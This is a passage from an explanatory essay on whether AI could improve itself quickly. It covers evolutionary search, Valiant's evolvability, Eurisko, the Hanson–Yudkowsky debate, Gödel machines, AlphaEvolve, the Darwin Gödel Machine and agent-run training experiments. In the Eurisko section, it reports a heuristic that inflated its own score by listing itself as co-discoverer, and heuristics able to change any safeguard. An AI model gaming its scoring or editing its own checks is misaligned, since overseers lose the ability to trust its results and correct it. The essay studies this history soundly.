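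The same effect appears on a small scale in how numbers are encoded. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so a search moving from 7 to 8 must flip four bits at once, which random mutation rarely does. In an alternative called Gray code, 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100, so an ordinary mutation that flips one bit is enough.

Wagner and Altenberg particularly emphasize modularity, where each genetic change affects mostly one function. In fruit flies, switching on a gene called *eyeless* in the wrong place makes a whole working eye grow on a wing or leg, because the parts of the eye develop together as a unit. To see why modularity helps, suppose that one mutation in ten improves some function. If each mutation also disturbs nine other functions, with an even chance of making each one worse, only one mutation in 5,120 improves the function without harming another. If mutations leave the other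 nine alone, the figure is still one in ten.

They also argue that evolvability can itself evolve, since genes influence what other genes do. This is the most interesting possibility for takeoff, because a search that kept getting better at finding improvements would speed up. But they say too little was known to judge how plausible the proposed mechanisms were. In a later essay, abstracted in Langdon's bibliography of the field, Altenberg qualified the case for modularity, arguing that modularity helps only if the ways a design readily varies are also ways that selection favors.

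### What selection can and can't learn

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, wanted to know which mechanisms could evolve in a realistic time and which could not. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning. Suppose an organism has to respond to n conditions, each either +1 or −1, such as whether each of n proteins is present. Let f(x) be the best response to a combination of conditions x, and r(x) the response that the organism makes, each also +1 or −1. If the combination x occurs with probability D(x), the organism's performance is:

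Perf = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

An organism that always responds correctly scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0. In each generation, selection compares a limited number of variants using only their overall scores, estimated from a limited number of experiences. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if selection can get close to a score of 1 for every function in the class, from any starting point, with the numbers of variants, experiences and generations growing like a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, rather than exponentially like 2ⁿ. These numbers may also grow at a similarly modest rate with the accuracy required.

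Suppose the best response is +1 only when conditions 1 and 4 are both +1. A mutation can add a condition to the organism's current rule, remove one or swap one for another, so with n possible conditions there are about n² variants to try. Valiant proves that selection can find any rule that requires every condition in some set to be +1, if all combinations of condition values are equally likely.

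A parity function is +1 when an odd number of the conditions in some hidden subset are +1. Any two parity functions with different subsets agree on exactly half the inputs, so every wrong guess scores 0, even one with a single condition wrong. With 40 conditions there are about a trillion possible subsets. Worden's sense organ is the same kind of problem if its 40 design choices help only when all are right. A computer 1,000 times faster could handle only ten more conditions in the same time. Valiant shows that the difficulty remains whatever mutations the search uses.

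But the difficulty comes from having only a total score. Parity is easy for a learner that can look at individual examples, because each example gives one equation about which conditions belong to the subset, and slightly more than 40 examples are usually enough to solve for all 40 conditions.

In 2008, Vitaly Feldman proved that a class of functions is evolvable in Valiant's sense if and only if a learner could efficiently learn it using only approximate scores of how closely proposed functions correlate with the target. Mutation and selection can therefore learn anything an efficient algorithm could learn from such scores, but nothing more. More informative scores let selection learn more. Feldman later showed that with graded responses and partial credit for near misses, it can learn some rules based on weighted votes, regardless of which conditions are common.

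Parity is an extreme case, and nobody knows how much of intelligence resembles it. Valiant suggests that evolution worked through a series of targets, each evolvable because of what had evolved before it. That fits the results from Avida. His theory limits blind search on any hardware, but not an AI that can examine its individual mistakes and work out what caused them.

### Searches that change their own search

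The simplest way for a search to improve itself is to adjust how much it mutates its candidates. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed such methods in Berlin from the 1960s onward. In Schwefel's version, each candidate carries its own mutation size, which mutates and passes to its offspring along with the design.

Suppose a design starts 1,000 units from the best setting. Mutations of about 100 units bring it closer quickly, but once it is within 10 units they nearly always overshoot. If the mutation size can shrink as the design improves, the search may keep halving the error every, say, 20 generations. That is much better than getting stuck, but the halving doesn't get faster. Selection can also favor mutations that are too small. Since most mutations do harm, a line of descent that hardly mutates does well over the next few generations, even if larger mutations would eventually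 have found something better.

Jürgen Schmidhuber went further in his 1987 diploma thesis and proposed evolving the programs that modify other programs. One population of programs works on the task. A second consists of methods for modifying the first, and each method is scored by the improvements it produces. A third population can modify the second, and so on.

The obstacle to evolving better ways to evolve is the number of tests required, which multiplies with each level. If judging one method of modifying programs takes 1,000 tests, and judging one way of improving such methods requires trying 1,000 of them, the second judgment takes a million tests. At the same ratio, a judgment one level higher takes a billion. A better method also has to save as many tests as it took to find. If finding it takes 100 million tests and it then reduces the number needed by 20%, it breaks even only after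 searches that would otherwise have needed a total of 500 million tests.

In 2001 Lee Spector introduced autoconstructive evolution, which avoids separate levels. Each program contains code for the task and code that constructs its offspring, so the methods of variation evolve together with the solutions. A program that makes poor offspring soon has no descendants. Early versions solved only simple problems, and it took until 2016 for Spector and his colleagues to report one that could solve some hard ones.

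In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve machine learning algorithms. Each candidate program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from each example. In the main experiments all three parts began empty, and evolution filled them with operations from a list of 65 that a student typically learns by the end of high school. Good programs are very rare among the possible ones. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in ten million did better than the standard method. Evolution found such programs five times as efficiently as random sampling, and its advantage grew on harder problems.

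In one experiment, the winning program included backpropagation, the calculation that gradient descent relies on in neural networks. This is an impressive result for mutation and selection, but the researchers had helped by allowing only operations that a two-layer network uses, fixing the length of each part of the program, and generating the training data with networks of the same kind.

They then removed those restrictions and used a task in which a program has to tell apart two kinds of object in small photographs. The experiment ran on about 10,000 processors for five days. At the reported speed of 2,000 to 10,000 candidates per second on each processor, it would have tested about 9 to 43 trillion candidates. The best program classified 84.06% of new images correctly, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network tuned with the same total amount of computing. The evolved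 program used several techniques that people had also invented, such as adding noise to the inputs.

By 2020 a two-layer network was a very old design. The evolved programs could not have caught up with the best human-designed ones, because their programming language had no loops or function calls and could not express some of the techniques used in the human designs. Catching up would have required a richer language, which the researchers would have had to design.

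Real and colleagues also started some searches from the evolved network and let it adapt, so that one discovery served as the starting point for another. When training was limited to ten passes through the data, all 30 runs evolved algorithms that made smaller adjustments as training went on, compared with 3 of 30 when there were a hundred passes. But the evolved learning algorithms never took over the search for better ones. Real and colleagues mention earlier proposals for self-improving programs by Schmidhuber and by Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, and say that their own work dropped the requirement that programs improve themselves.

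So the gains added up, but they did little to speed up later gains. Adjustable mutation sizes kept progress from slowing, Spector's programs eventually reached harder problems, and AutoML-Zero built on its own discoveries for a round or so. None of this work showed improvement continuing to accelerate because the search had improved itself.

### What each side can take from this

The more direct evidence favors a slow takeoff. When evolutionary search succeeded, it usually did so through intermediate stages that were useful in themselves, and Koza's group needed far more computing for each new kind of result. People also supplied the most important parts: the encoding, the tests and the rewards for simpler steps. As long as people have to supply these, a faster computer mostly means that the search reaches its stalling point sooner.

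People who expect a fast takeoff can reply that if human choices were the bottleneck, an AI that could make those choices well would remove it. Over thirty years passed between Friedberg's failure and Koza's book, and much of what changed was how people encoded the programs. An AI that found an equally important encoding in an afternoon could make sudden progress on existing hardware. But people have found better encodings only occasionally and with difficulty, and it isn't clear that one such discovery makes the next easier. A fast takeoff by this route would need a long series of such discoveries, or one with an enormous effect.

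The record is strong evidence against a fast takeoff from blind evolutionary search alone. It is much weaker evidence about AI that understands the code it is changing, because none of these searches used such an AI. In newer systems such as AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes the changes, so the variation is no longer blind, but these systems still rely on a test to select which changes to keep.

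## Programs that rewrite themselves, from Eurisko to the Gödel machine

Genetic programming makes its changes at random. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted a program whose changes were guided by heuristics, rules of thumb about what is worth trying. In one of his experiments, simulated animals barely improved with random mutations but improved quickly when heuristics chose the mutations. His program Eurisko, which he began in 1976, also applied its heuristics to one another, so in principle it could get better at finding improvements.

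### Heuristics that change heuristics

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which started with 115 ideas from set theory and several hundred heuristics. One heuristic was to look for examples of any new concept. By modifying and combining its ideas, AM arrived at arithmetic and prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, it began to define useless concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to under 10%, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984).

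Lenat thought AM's heuristics, which he had written for sets, worked poorly once the program moved on to numbers. He wanted a program that would produce new heuristics as it ran, but his attempts failed for years. In *EURISKO* (1983), he blames the encoding. AM stored each concept as a few lines of Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, so a small change often gave another meaningful concept. But many heuristics had conditions or actions longer than a page of code, and almost any change ruined them. Lenat gradually split each heuristic into dozens of short labelled parts. As the average part shrank from 60 lines to 3, changes began to produce useful heuristics. Friedberg's and Koza's contrasting results with evolved programs had a similar explanation.

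In one case, Eurisko applied a rule that successful methods should be used more widely, and loosened another heuristic's conditions by replacing an AND with an OR. The new conditions were met much more often, but the heuristic was never relevant in the additional cases. Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. After a trial period, it kept one that forbade replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

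### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each player in the 1981 national championship had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Each ship's design involved about 50 settings, so nobody could test every combination. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the rules and a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko simulated a battle, compared the winning fleet with the losing one, proposed rules to explain the result and tested them in further battles. It ran about 10,000 battles.

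The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also included a tiny ship that ordinary weapons couldn't hit, an idea that came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat had outlasted the rest of its fleet. In its first match the fleet lost 50 ships but destroyed 19 of the opponent's 20. Later opponents gave up early or without firing a shot.

For 1982 the organisers changed the rules and published the final version only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that in the first year this would have been too little time to design a winning fleet. But some of the general heuristics from 1981 still applied, such as one that recommended nearly extreme designs, and Eurisko's new fleet won again. In this small case, a program improved faster because of heuristics it had found earlier. The organisers said they would end the tournaments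 if Lenat won a third time, so he stopped entering.

It is uncertain how much of this was Eurisko's doing. Lenat let it run overnight and went through the results each morning, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. If he did this once for every 12 hours of machine time, the 1,300 hours he reports would have involved about a hundred reviews. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a post on LessWrong, considers even 40% too generous, because Lenat was promoting his software, and treats Eurisko as a tool for tedious simulations. Lenat does say that all the innovative designs came from the program, and that nobody connected with it had ever played the game. Still, he was part of the improvement loop, and his corrections saved the program a lot of time.

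### Why Eurisko ran down

Eurisko kept a list of tasks for each subject. Its list for the game Traveller shrank as the program ran out of things to try, and after some days it merged the remaining tasks into its general list for games. In mathematics, Eurisko ran for about 500 hours and produced 1,000 new concepts, of which 200 seemed interesting. Only 11 of those were valuable heuristics, and none was a powerful new heuristic for set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had already found most of what a shallow search could reach.

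Eurisko's changes to itself worked less well the deeper they went. It often found useful concepts but only occasionally found useful heuristics. Testing a heuristic took about ten times as much work as testing a concept, because it could require creating and testing a dozen concepts. Lenat had also stored the program's control code in a form that Eurisko could edit, and he reports that its edits "always resulted in bugs".

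A system that can rewrite its own test may raise its score without getting better at anything, and Eurisko had a problem of this kind. One new heuristic quickly earned nearly the highest possible score, and Lenat couldn't at first see why. Whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the heuristics could change any part of the program, including any safeguard against this, Lenat had to set aside a small section of code that they could not change.

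By 1982, Eurisko had improved some of its own methods, but those improvements had led to further improvements only briefly. Lenat later turned to Cyc, a project to enter a vast amount of everyday knowledge by hand.

### The argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from this history on the Extropians mailing list in September 1998. Hanson thought Lenat had learned that researchers had already found most of the big ideas in AI, and that further progress would come from collecting many small pieces of knowledge. He argued that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of AI, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else.

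In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied, "Lenat's wrong." He argued that Eurisko had succeeded because of one big insight, that heuristics can improve heuristics, while Cyc had relied on small ones and failed. He added that the central idea of general relativity fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. That is a fair answer to the one-page argument, but it also partly supports Hanson, since people spend those years learning the many smaller ideas they need to use the big one. Eurisko fits both accounts. Applying heuristics to heuristics was a single idea, but it produced almost nothing until Lenat had spent several years reworking how the program stored them.

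They also disagreed about what this meant for speed. Hanson argued that growth would be gradual because people try the easiest large improvements first, so each later one is harder, which offsets the advantage of being smarter. He added that the whole economy improves together, mostly through small steps, and asked why an isolated AI would find a long series of easy, large improvements to its own design.

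In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) expected "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He argued that progress would be very easy if each gain in intelligence made the AI efficient enough to find the next one, and very hard if it didn't. He thought people might spend a long time adding computers and adjusting the code before the AI made its breakthrough.

His either-or argument doesn't establish a sudden rise. In a chain of machines like Good's, gains that halve each round soon become negligible. If each gain is instead 1% larger than the last, the process sustains itself, but the gains take about 70 rounds to double in size. Whether the process continues may be a yes-or-no question, but it can continue slowly. Hanson's question was the better one, and he and Yudkowsky took it up again in 2008.

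### Seed AI

Yudkowsky distrusted historical comparisons because nothing in nature had ever redesigned itself. Evolution improved human brains from outside, and the smarter brains did not make natural selection work any better. He used the term seed AI for an AI designed to understand and rewrite its own program, which makes it both the designer and the design. Its rate of improvement therefore depends on its current ability, y, a relation he wrote as y′ = P(y). He used the equation only to show why the comparisons fail, and said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow it.

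He developed the idea further in 2001. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) summarizes his definition of recursive self-improvement as improvement that increases the capacity to improve, not just performance at particular tasks. For example, an AI that gets better at designing learning algorithms, unlike one that only gets better at chess, may make its next improvement sooner.

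Steady and accelerating improvement can be hard to tell apart early on. Suppose two systems start with a score of 100 and gain 10 points in the first month. One keeps gaining 10 points a month, while the other also gets better at improving, so each month's gain is 10% larger than the last.

| Time | Gains stay the same | Gains grow by 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 130 | 133 |
| 1 year | 220 | 314 |
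| 3 years | 460 | 3,091 |

After three months the difference could easily be measurement error. The example also assumes that the gains keep growing at the same rate, and Eurisko's did not.

In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy divided self-modifying programs into three kinds, a classification that Zhang and colleagues adopt. The first kind only changes its own code, as certain computer viruses do to avoid detection. The second improves its performance within a fixed method, which brings diminishing returns. The third improves its own ability to improve, which is called strong self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues say no deployed system has convincingly achieved it.

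### Which layers of a mind can change

In February 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in a discussion with Yudkowsky on the SL4 list, compared degrees of self-modification to changes in a brain. An ordinary human brain can acquire new knowledge and new ways of learning, but its low-level learning mechanisms stay fixed. An enhanced brain might add new chemical signals or change how its neurons conduct. A more radically altered brain could rebuild itself at the molecular level and replace its neurons with something entirely different.

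Yudkowsky classed the changes an ordinary brain undergoes as weak self-improvement and the two more radical kinds of change as strong. He thought the strong kinds corresponded, for an AI, to deliberately changing the contents of its mind and deliberately changing its source code. Human culture is weak self-improvement in this sense, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge while the brain stays the same. This was in effect Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson, who had argued in 1998 that cultures are self-enhancing because they can change what they teach the young.

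Goertzel's list describes what a mind can change but gives no timescale. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, was more cautious about speed than he had been in 1998. He wrote that human evolution and culture had both grown roughly exponentially, but that it would not be safe to assume the same of a self-improving AI, which might grow more slowly than an exponential curve at first and faster later. On this view, an AI could improve slowly at first even with full access to its source code. Eurisko's failure to edit its control code shows why such access may be of little use to a program that doesn't understand what it is editing.

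### The Gödel machine

In 1987, Schmidhuber proposed evolving the methods of evolution. He later designed a program that would change itself only when it could prove that the change was worthwhile. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), he named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a mathematical statement can refer to itself.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms, which describe its hardware, its own initial code, what it may assume about the environment, and its goal. The goal takes the form of a utility function, for example the total reward that the machine expects from now until the end of its life at time T:

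u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each moment and E means the expected value. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites along with attempted proofs about them. It carries out a rewrite only after proving that

u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of this inequality includes any better rewrites the machine would find later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 days left, earns 1 point a day, and finds a rewrite that would raise this to 1.1 points but end the search for anything better. Switching now would earn 1,100 points. If another 100 days of searching would turn up a rewrite worth 1.3 points a day, waiting would earn 100 + 900 × 1.3 = 1,270 points, so the machine should wait. If finding that better rewrite would take 800 days, waiting would earn only 1,060 points, so the machine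 should switch at once.

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal" in this sense if the axioms are consistent. He points out that utility counts the effects of all later rewrites, so one proof covers improvements to the machine, improvements to its way of improving, and so on. His 1987 proposal would have needed a new round of tests at each of these levels.

A rewrite is "globally optimal" only in the sense that switching to it now is better than waiting for whatever the machine's own proof searcher would otherwise find, so a very different program might do far better. The theorem also depends on the axioms describing the world accurately. If they leave out an important danger, a rewrite that the machine has proved beneficial may still destroy it. And the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will find a useful rewrite soon, or at all.

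### Why useful proofs are hard to find

The initial proof searcher runs every short program that might generate a proof, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. Suppose the programming language has 10 instructions and the program that finds the needed proof is 20 instructions long. It is one of 10²⁰ programs of that length, so it gets about 1/10²⁰ of the time. Even if it needs only a millionth of a second to run, the search takes around 10¹⁴ seconds, or three million years. Schmidhuber shows that this overhead doesn't grow as the proof problems become harder, which computer scientists call an optimal order of complexity, but it could still be far too large for the machine to finish.

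He answers that the machine can speed up its own proof searcher, and that programmers can supply useful theorems as extra axioms. Some proofs should be easy. If a rewrite would double a subroutine's speed and take almost no time to carry out, the machine may be able to prove it worthwhile without working out the exact utility. But the machine has to find its first such proof with the slow searcher, and people have to choose the right axioms. He leaves open which theorems would make the machine practical.

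Other useful proofs may not exist. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove to be one. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much about such improvements either. That seems doubtful, because people constantly adopt changes that they have tested but not proven to be improvements. A Gödel machine can use test results as evidence if its axioms include suitable rules of probability, but unlike an engineer, it must prove that the evidence justifies a change before making it.

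### Objections to self-improvement in general

Checking a successor is a problem for any system that improves itself, and it seems hardest when the successor is smarter. For a machine that relies on proof, the difficulty is partly mathematical. Suppose that before handing control to a successor that also acts on proofs, the machine must prove that everything the successor proves will be true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that even about its own proofs, let alone those of a successor with stronger axioms.

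The machine may not need such a broad guarantee. It could prove that a new subroutine gives the same answers as the old one in half the time, without proving anything about the successor's reasoning in general. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. For example, a person who could never find the factors of a very large number can check them by multiplication. This reply works well for faster code and mathematical proofs, but less well for a successor's judgement about long projects or its behaviour in untested situations. A self-improvement loop may run faster if it doesn't wait for reliable evidence on those questions, but it may also go wrong.

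A self-improving system might also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse. When fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, Eurisko took this as a sign that it was stuck and tried a very different fleet next. Schmidhuber argues that the Gödel machine avoids the problem because it weighs each rewrite against everything it might find later. In principle, that lets it accept a temporary loss for a larger gain. But if its proof searcher can't find a path to a better design in the time available, the machine keeps its current one.

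Another objection is that a program cut off from the world can't gain information by working on itself. Suppose a program a million bits long runs alone for a billion steps and writes a successor. The original program and the number of steps are enough to specify that successor, and the number of steps adds only about 30 bits. In this strict sense the successor contains almost no new information, however long its code is.

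But a program can become more capable without gaining information. The rules of Traveller already implied that Eurisko's fleet would beat the usual designs, yet the players didn't know it until they lost. In a game or in mathematics, computation might keep turning rules into skill for a long time, but it can't supply missing facts about the world. Lenat observed that a discovery program experimenting in a simulator built on Newton's physics might find Newton's laws but never Einstein's. A self-improving AI could therefore advance quickly in mathematics and programming while its progress in other sciences depended on new observations.

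### Self-reference in language models

Zhang and colleagues ask what a large language model would need to improve itself indefinitely. They start from the work of the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s began studying how a machine could build a copy of itself. He thought that machines below a critical level of complexity could build only simpler machines, but that above it the process could "become explosive". This idea is close to Good's intelligence explosion, although von Neumann was concerned with self-reproduction.

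Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine carries a description of itself. It both follows this description to build a new machine and copies the description into that machine. A computer program can print its own code by the same method. Kleene's second recursion theorem generalizes this. For any computable function f that transforms programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. Programmers can therefore write a program as if it had access to its own complete source code.

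Zhang and colleagues choose a transformation that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and changes the code accordingly. By Kleene's theorem, some program does all this to itself, and its output can be the next program in a series. They call a program's ability to simulate itself "introspection", and conjecture that a system needs this ability to keep improving itself without human help.

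According to one review, current language models have only "quasi-introspection". They can report some things about their own processing, but there is no evidence that they have complete access to the numerical settings that determine their behaviour or can change them at will. In the studies reviewed, models that repeatedly criticize and revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revisions often make the reasoning worse. Training successive models on earlier models' output can also reduce the variety of what they produce, a process known as model collapse. These findings fit the objection that a closed system gains no new information.

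The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that a self-simulating program can exist. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee any gain in performance, and they prove that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement. It also doesn't help much with speed, because a program that simulates itself step by step has to do at least as much work as it would by running.

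The conjecture may also set too strict a condition for takeoff. It concerns a self-contained program that can change every part of itself. A group of AI systems could instead build a successor as an ordinary engineering project, keeping its code and settings in files, running experiments on other computers and using tests to compare the results. None of those systems would need to simulate itself, just as human researchers don't need to understand their own brains to build better AI. Recent systems that rewrite parts of their own software, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, already work more like this, and have replaced proof with outside tests.

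## Evolutionary search led by language models

Random changes to working code nearly always make it worse, so earlier attempts to evolve programs depended heavily on encoding the programs well. Large language models are trained on code written by people, so the changes they propose usually run and often resemble ideas that have worked elsewhere.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a program that trains an image classifier using a standard method called Adam. The language model suggests a variant, AdamW, and comments that it is generally better. The edit adds 20 characters, which random typing from a set of about 100 symbols would produce about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. A search guided by human habits tests far fewer useless candidates, though it might miss designs as strange as Thompson's circuit.

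### FunSearch

Google DeepMind (2023) announced FunSearch that December and claimed to have made the first discoveries in open mathematical problems using language models. One of the problems was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. The grid has three positions along each axis, and lines may wrap around its edges. In two dimensions, the largest set has 4 of the 9 points. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the largest known set had 496 until Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues presented a larger one in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

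FunSearch evolved a short function for choosing points, rather than having the language model list them directly, and an ordinary program checked the resulting set. People wrote the rest of the code around that function, and the results depended a lot on how well they wrote it.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same idea to whole files of code. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes the fitness function. The system then repeats this cycle:

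1. It draws a parent program from an archive of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. A language model replies with an edit, which consists of a passage to find in the parent and new code to replace it.
4. The system makes the edit and tests the new program, starting with the easiest tests so that bad candidates drop out cheaply.
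5. It stores the new program in the archive with its scores.

AlphaEvolve's archive keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, because a search that loses its variety tends to stall. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, proposes changes to programs quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally proposes a better one.

FunSearch needed millions of proposals from its language model, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands. AutoML-Zero had tested trillions of candidates, although the three systems worked on different problems. Because AlphaEvolve has fewer candidates to test, it can spend longer on each. A FunSearch test could take at most 20 minutes on one processor, while an AlphaEvolve test can take about 100 hours of computing. A million 20-minute tests would take about 330,000 hours, and 3,000 tests of 100 hours would take 300,000. Better proposals therefore haven't necessarily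 reduced the total computing time, but they have made slower tests practical. This matters for takeoff because long tests were the reason rerunning evolution required so much computing.

### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which accounts for much of the computing in a neural network. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it at two levels multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they either worked only in an arithmetic with two numbers or couldn't be reused on larger matrices.

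The new method needs about 2% fewer multiplications than Strassen's at each level of reuse. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix takes five levels, which brings the saving to about 10%. The method saves nothing on real numbers, because one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method indirectly, by evolving a program through 15 mutations that searches for such methods by gradient descent. It also worked on more than 50 other mathematical problems, matching the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beating it in about 20%. The improvements could be small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, one more than the previous record.

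Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. It evolved a short formula for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres. Those resources would otherwise be wasted. Another evolved rule decides how to divide large matrix multiplications into blocks that suit the chip. This rule made an important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster on average and cut total training time by 1%.

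### A closed loop that is still weak

Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's edits, so in this case an AI system helped to improve the training of its own successors, but the effect was small. Based on the figures, the routine took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say the feedback loops for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve are "on the order of ...". If each round took six months and cut training time by another 1%, training time would halve after 69 rounds, or about 34 years. A shorter training run doesn't by itself make the next saving easier to find.

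The time saved is a better argument for a fast takeoff. Optimizing the routine had previously taken engineers several months, and with AlphaEvolve it took days. If most research tasks could be done that much faster, each round of improvement could be much shorter. But people still chose the routine and supplied the test, and Google still had to train the next model.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

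*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that modifies its own code. It tests its changes on programming problems, whereas the original Gödel machine required proof that a change would help.

Their system evolves coding agents, each made up of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model tools and instructions. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that scored well and have few working offspring. A separate language model reads the records of the parent's failures and suggests one improvement, which the parent makes to a copy of its own code. If the copy can still edit code, the system tests it further and adds it to the archive.

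After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems from SWE-bench, up from 20% for the first agent. These problems come from real software projects. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. A programmer would recognize most of the improvements. For example, the agents learned to replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

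The researchers also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The scores below come from the smaller sets of problems they used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

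When the first agent made all the changes, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so self-modification accounts for about 11 points of the gain. This is some of the clearest evidence that a self-improvement loop can help, but more than half of the gain didn't depend on it. The archive mattered more than self-modification. The best agent's lineage included two agents that scored worse than their parents, much as the route to EQU in Avida passed through a harmful mutation.

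The Polyglot results also show how selection can make a system look better than it is. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 problems used to select it but only 30.7% on the full benchmark, probably because it had been lucky with those 50. Luck is less likely to explain the advantage over the reduced versions, since three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

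One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version without self-modification. The full test of an agent, on 60 problems, cost about $350. Roughly half of the 80 new agents worked well enough to be given the full test, so testing must have used well over half of the budget. Koza had also found that testing used most of the resources in his work with simulated circuits.

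The underlying language model stayed fixed throughout, so the result is only limited evidence about takeoff. Better tools can help a model use more of its ability, but they can't keep raising that ability indefinitely. The gains also transferred unevenly to other models. On SWE-bench, the evolved code raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19% to 59.5%, but the agent evolved on Polyglot raised its score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

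The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed too. Jenny Zhang and colleagues warn that evolving these rules as well could take exponentially more computing. Schmidhuber's 1987 proposal had the same difficulty.

### Successors that run experiments

An agent can be good at solving problems without being good at producing better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore takes into account how well an agent's descendants perform. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its tools while working on a task.

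These systems mostly change the code around a model. A stronger loop would have to improve how developers train the model itself, and by 2026 several groups had built agents that run machine-learning experiments. The simplest design is AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch. Its agent edits training code, runs a fixed-length experiment, keeps or discards the change, and repeats this overnight without supervision (*Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers*, 2026).

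In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), a group of agents used a similar loop to improve three training recipes (the code and settings for training a model). *Athanor* (2026) lets a team of agents work on the later stages of training. Each agent can read the others' results in a shared record and plan its next experiment while earlier ones are still running, which saves time if there are enough processors to run the experiments at once.

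Such loops can be cheap when each experiment is small. The one in *Agentic-imodels* (2026) typically ran for 50 to 200 rounds, and all the final experiments generated about 70 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. Repeating the experiments that used Claude would take three months of a $100 subscription. Training a leading model costs far more, so a loop that has to test its ideas at that scale can't run hundreds of rounds so easily.

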